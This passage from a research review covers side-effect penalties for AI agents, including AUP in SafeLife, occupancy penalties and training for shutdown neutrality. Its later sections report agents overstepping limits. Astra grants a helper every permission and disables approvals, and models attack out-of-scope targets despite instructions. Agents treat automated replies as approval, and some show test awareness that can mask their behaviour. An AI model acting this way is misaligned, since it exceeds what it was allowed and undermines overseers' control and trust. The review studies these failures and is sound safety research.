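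An agent that relies on its own model may therefore misjudge harm without any outcome data exposing the error. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses the agent's internal causal model to define one kind of harm, as the expected result of a decision in cases where a baseline decision would have turned out well. If the model is correct and the baseline is no treatment, the chance of death in those cases is 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.2 for Treatment 2. An agent with a mistaken model could calculate the same chance of death for both treatments.

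Harm can be bounded even when the joint distribution is unknown. If only 1% of treated patients die, the treatment can't have killed more than 1% of them. Richens and colleagues describe how to calculate tight upper bounds when the model is unknown. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) considers software that helps experts make predictions. In this setting, harm occurs when an expert who would have been right alone is wrong with the software's help. Under certain assumptions, observational data are enough to estimate or bound the average harm, and designers can then choose settings that keep it below a set level.

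The problem of chaos would return even with a perfect model. Suppose the agent's slightest movement reshuffles the weather, and a hurricane has a 0.5 chance of striking whether or not the agent moves. If the agent moves, there is a 0.25 chance that the hurricane strikes only because the agent moved, and an equal chance that moving prevents it. Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty doesn't count this, because the hurricane's probability is unchanged, but a penalty on counterfactual harm adds a quarter of a hurricane's harm every time the agent moves.

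As a compromise, designers could compare probabilities given everything the agent knows when it acts. This would ignore the hurricane, since the agent can't tell which way it has changed the weather. It would detect trammelling, because the agent knows which circumstances it is in and changes the chance of shutdown there from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0. But it would miss the difference between the two treatments, because the doctor doesn't know which patients would have lived, and each patient has a 0.2 chance of dying either way. To reject Treatment 2 and still ignore the hurricane, the designers would need to distinguish a drug that poisons people from a movement that stirs the air, which would require a model of how each action leads to harm as well as how often.

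## Whether the constraints work beyond small gridworlds

A designer can work out every consequence of an action when there are only two treatments or one vase on a belt. In larger environments, an agent has to estimate its penalty from experience, usually with a neural network, and a poor estimate can make a sound penalty fail. Researchers have tested AUP and penalties based on trusted behaviour under these conditions, mostly in simulators. OpenAI and the UK government have measured how often language-model agents cause side effects, but those tests don't include an impact penalty.

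### AUP in SafeLife

AUP's first tests used grids with a few dozen possible states, where nothing happened by chance. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to SafeLife, the collection of tasks based on the Game of Life, whose random levels have billions of possible states. An agent in SafeLife can disturb a moving pattern just by walking up to it, because cells in the eight squares around the agent cannot come to life or die.

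The agent earns reward for building grey patterns or removing red ones. The reward ignores green patterns, so they correspond to the vase. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells at the end of an episode are from where they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern adds about 4 to the score.

Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary goal because random goals like those in the gridworlds would have taken far too much experience to learn. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned from the agent's observations to compress each view of the grid into one number. This number became the auxiliary reward, although nobody had designed it to mean anything. Over the next million steps, a second network learned how much of this reward the agent could obtain after each action. The agent then trained with the penalty, whose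 weight rose gradually.

The main comparison was with an agent that used the same learning algorithm and no penalty:

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | AUP's reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, with more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, with random disturbances | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

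An agent with a simpler penalty, based on the number of cells that differed from the starting state, caused fewer side effects than AUP in the second and fourth tasks but earned less reward. When nothing else in the level moves, that number closely tracks the side-effect score. With random disturbances, this agent wandered erratically and usually earned no reward. Penalties that use the starting state as a baseline would be expected to do badly there, because they count changes the agent didn't cause.

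SafeLife's creators had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance. Turner and colleagues suggest that this may be true of optimal agents but not of agents that are still learning, because the penalty might act as a hint that helps them learn. If so, AUP's higher rewards are weak evidence of how much the penalty would reduce a very capable maximiser's performance.

In separate runs on the first task, AUP no longer earned more than the unpenalised agent, and the result depended heavily on the penalty weight:

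| Final penalty weight | Side-effect score | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 4.25 | 31.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

A penalty weight of 0.1 halved the side effects with almost no loss of reward. At higher weights, reward fell faster than side effects did, so the penalty reduced damage mostly by making the agent do less of its task, and at a weight of 5 the agent stopped moving.

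Adding auxiliary goals reduced side effects in the gridworlds without lowering the reward, but in SafeLife, going from one goal to four cut the reward from 30.9 to 9.6 and raised the side-effect score from 2.19 to 3.77. This surprised Turner and colleagues, who had no firm explanation. They suspect that one goal can be enough because damage that hinders one goal tends to hinder others. That would explain why a single meaningless number worked as a goal, but not why four worked worse. Perhaps the networks estimated the extra goals badly, since more complicated auxiliary rewards proved harder to learn.

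AUP's advantage also shrank as the levels became more varied. In the main comparison, agents were trained and tested on the same eight levels. When every episode used a new level, the version of AUP that kept its reward intact lowered the side-effect score from 5.04 to 3.95, or by about a fifth, compared with about half in the main comparison.

The score counts only damage to patterns whose value the researchers had already decided. SafeLife agents can't build a helper or interfere with their own estimates, so these experiments don't test the subagent problem. The penalty shapes what an agent learns, so it doesn't stop the agent from breaking things while it is learning. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* later addressed AUP's sensitivity to the penalty weight.

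### Occupancy penalties in simulators

A penalty that keeps an agent near trusted behaviour can measure differences in either the agent's actions or the states it visits. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan tested both in *Correlated Proxies* on three simulators of real tasks, a language model and one gridworld. In each simulator, they trained the agent on a flawed reward and measured its true reward separately.

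In the traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The flawed reward is average speed, and the true reward falls as total commuting time rises. Without a penalty, the autonomous cars blocked the slip roads onto the motorway, so motorway traffic sped up while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely. In the pandemic simulator, the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the flawed reward leaves out the political downsides of some decisions. In the third simulator, the agent gives insulin to people with diabetes, and the flawed reward puts saving money on insulin ahead of their health.

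No formula gives the difference between two occupancy measures in environments this large. The researchers therefore trained another network to tell the agent's states and actions from those of the trusted policy. Its output estimates how much more often the agent visits each one, and the agent loses reward accordingly. These are the median true rewards over five training runs:

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) |
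| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented the disasters in the first row, but they differed in how far they let the agent improve on the trusted policy. For insulin, the occupancy penalty closed 86% of the gap between the trusted policy and an agent trained on the true reward. It closed 84% of the gap for traffic and only 11% for the pandemic. The KL penalty on actions closed 70% for traffic and almost none for the other two.

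In the insulin simulator, an agent that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the trusted policy's actions, but the small reductions add up until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy responds to this change in glucose, even when each action differs only slightly from the trusted policy's.

Occupancy penalties were not always reliable, though. One version used KL divergence and compared only states, not actions. It had a good median in the traffic simulator, −1.34, but the standard deviation across the five runs was 22.6. One run ending almost as badly as an unpenalised agent would produce a spread of about that size, and a designer who trains only one agent could get such a run.

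The results also come from the best penalty weight, which designers couldn't identify without the true reward. However, the occupancy penalties did fairly well over a wider range of weights than the action penalties. Because the true reward is a single total, these experiments can't show whether a policy reduced one harm while increasing another.

The language-model test doesn't compare penalties on actions with penalties on occupancy, because the two are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer. A chi-squared penalty scored 16.94 and the usual KL penalty 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the trusted model and 9.16 with no penalty. The "true" reward was a larger reward model, not people's judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues expect action and occupancy penalties to diverge once language models train on long conversations or use tools, where most of the models' side effects on the outside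 world would arise, but they didn't test this.

### Training agents to choose run lengths at random

Thornley's shutdown proposal depends on whether training can produce an agent with no preference between short and long runs. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tried to train such an agent in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. They still used small gridworlds, but they tested a training method instead of a penalty written by hand.

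In the main example, a run ends after four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The grid contains coins worth 1, 2 and 3. The best coin the agent can reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long run, so an ordinary agent would learn to press the button every time.

The new reward function groups runs into a series. In the i-th run of the series, a coin of value c pays

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

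where N is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m makes the best short run worth as much as the best long one. The first factor lowers the reward for lengths the agent has used often. With λ = 0.9 and two possible lengths, an agent that has just had two long runs would have its reward multiplied by 0.9 for a third long run and by 1.11 for a short one.

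The agent can't tell which run of the series it is in, so it can't alternate between the lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that it does best by choosing between the lengths at random with equal probability and then collecting as much as it can in that run.

They measure "usefulness", the share of the available coins that the agent collects given the length it chose, and "neutrality", the entropy of its choice of length. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 bit if the agent chooses each equally often, 0.47 bits if it presses the button nine times in ten, and 0 if it always does the same thing. Across nine gridworlds, the agents learned to be both useful and neutral. They did not need many more runs than ordinary agents to learn to collect coins effectively.

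This is good evidence that the reward function trains the behaviour it rewards, but weaker evidence about shutdown. Each choice in these grids fixes the length of the run, whereas an agent in the world can only change the probabilities of different lengths. The claim that a neutral agent won't give anything up to change those probabilities still rests on Thornley's argument about how training generalises. The method also relies on the agent not knowing where it is in the series of runs. An agent that had a memory or noticed some clue could earn more reward by deliberately alternating between short and long runs, which is not the same as lacking a preference between them.

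The learning algorithm may also matter. Thornley and colleagues cite an earlier gridworld test in which the Rainbow algorithm let operators interrupt it, while A2C learned to resist interruption. Their own method works even though it uses an algorithm from the same family as A2C. Cullen and colleagues have since trained language models to be neutral too.

### Side effects of language-model agents at work

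Language-model agents now send emails, edit code and buy things, so their side effects fall on real accounts and files. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from simulated workplaces with messaging, web browsing, project management and sales software. The tasks include ambiguous instructions and items that are easy to confuse, but each one has a safe way to finish. OpenAI tested its models with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the agent when it must stop and ask the user. The table gives the rates of unwanted outcomes for Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

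| Outcome | Sol | Sol with policy | Astra | Astra with policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Asking before acting cut Sol's overall rate by more than half, which supports having agents ask people rather than penalising change. It helped Astra much less and didn't reduce its data leaks.

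Destruction, the standard example in the literature on side effects, was among the rarest outcomes. A penalty on lost options could easily miss the common ones. For example, an agent that emails a private file to a stranger can still do everything it could before. The leak can't be undone, but a reachability penalty would apply only if the description of the world included who had seen the file.

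OpenAI also replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, with a language model imitating the tools' responses. A monitoring model looked for actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, and flagged 34 cases for Astra (0.063%) and 73 for Sol (0.135%). These rates are far below those in the workplace tests because OpenAI designed the workplace tasks to provoke mistakes.

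One flagged case resembles the worry about agents that build other agents. A user asked Astra to set up a helper that would run every hour to fix failing tests and merge the results. Astra gave the helper every available permission on three connected systems and turned off approval for individual actions. This is a side effect even if no damage follows, because the helper gained far more power than the task required. AUP's penalty on gains is meant to discourage this, but it can do so only if the calculation counts the helper's abilities as the agent's own.

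OpenAI acknowledges weaknesses in the replay. The monitor judged the models partly by their written reasoning. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. However, a model's awareness of a test can be missing from its written reasoning.

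### Actions outside the permitted scope

Unrequested actions are easier to identify in security tests, because the testers write down which systems the agent may attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sets this scope for each task and checks the transcripts for violations. In July 2026, Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reported AISI's finding that every model it tested had at least sometimes tried to reach its goal through a prohibited or out-of-scope action. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests.

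In September, AISI published a test of how often OpenAI's models attack software projects outside their task. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra carried out a full attack in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. The runs were simulated, and the safeguards that normally block such activity were off.

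OpenAI's system card gives a lower figure, 60 of 499 runs (12%), for what seems to be the same test. The two figures may come from different rounds of testing, but the reason for the gap is unclear. The card also reports that the figure fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%) when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Clear instructions had a similar effect in Schlatter's shutdown experiment.

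Asking for permission worked less well, because it protects people only if the agent waits for a person to answer. Astra often asked before attacking, which the two older models never did, and received an automated instruction to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

The ranking of the models also depends on the test. OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier, forbidden target in the surrounding systems. Sol made a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none, which reverses AISI's ranking. OpenAI's training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and its effect evidently carried over better to one unfamiliar temptation than to another. A low rate in one test is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be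 low in another.

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its September results, since Astra may have attacked because it thought nothing was real. An earlier incident shows that agents can also do this on the live internet. Scientific American reports that AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs with internet access. The tests involved seven models, but 17 of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed, and called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new".

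These figures also go out of date quickly. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI has since tested a successor to Astra, and that the new model broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. The test measured what the model can do when asked, so it doesn't show how often the model does things nobody asked for.

AISI's September test measures the problem but doesn't test a penalty. OpenAI's confirmation policy and its training against unauthorised actions limit side effects, but they rely on people to say which actions need permission, and neither compares the agent's effects with a baseline. The KL penalty used to train many language models does have a baseline, but that baseline is a base model's answers, not the state a user's files would have been in without the agent's actions.

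Simulated workplaces would be good for testing an impact penalty on such agents. Testers can run the same simulation with and without the agent, which gives them a baseline that is hard to get in the real world. They would also have to report how much work the agent still did, because the SafeLife agent that never moved had a perfect side-effect score.
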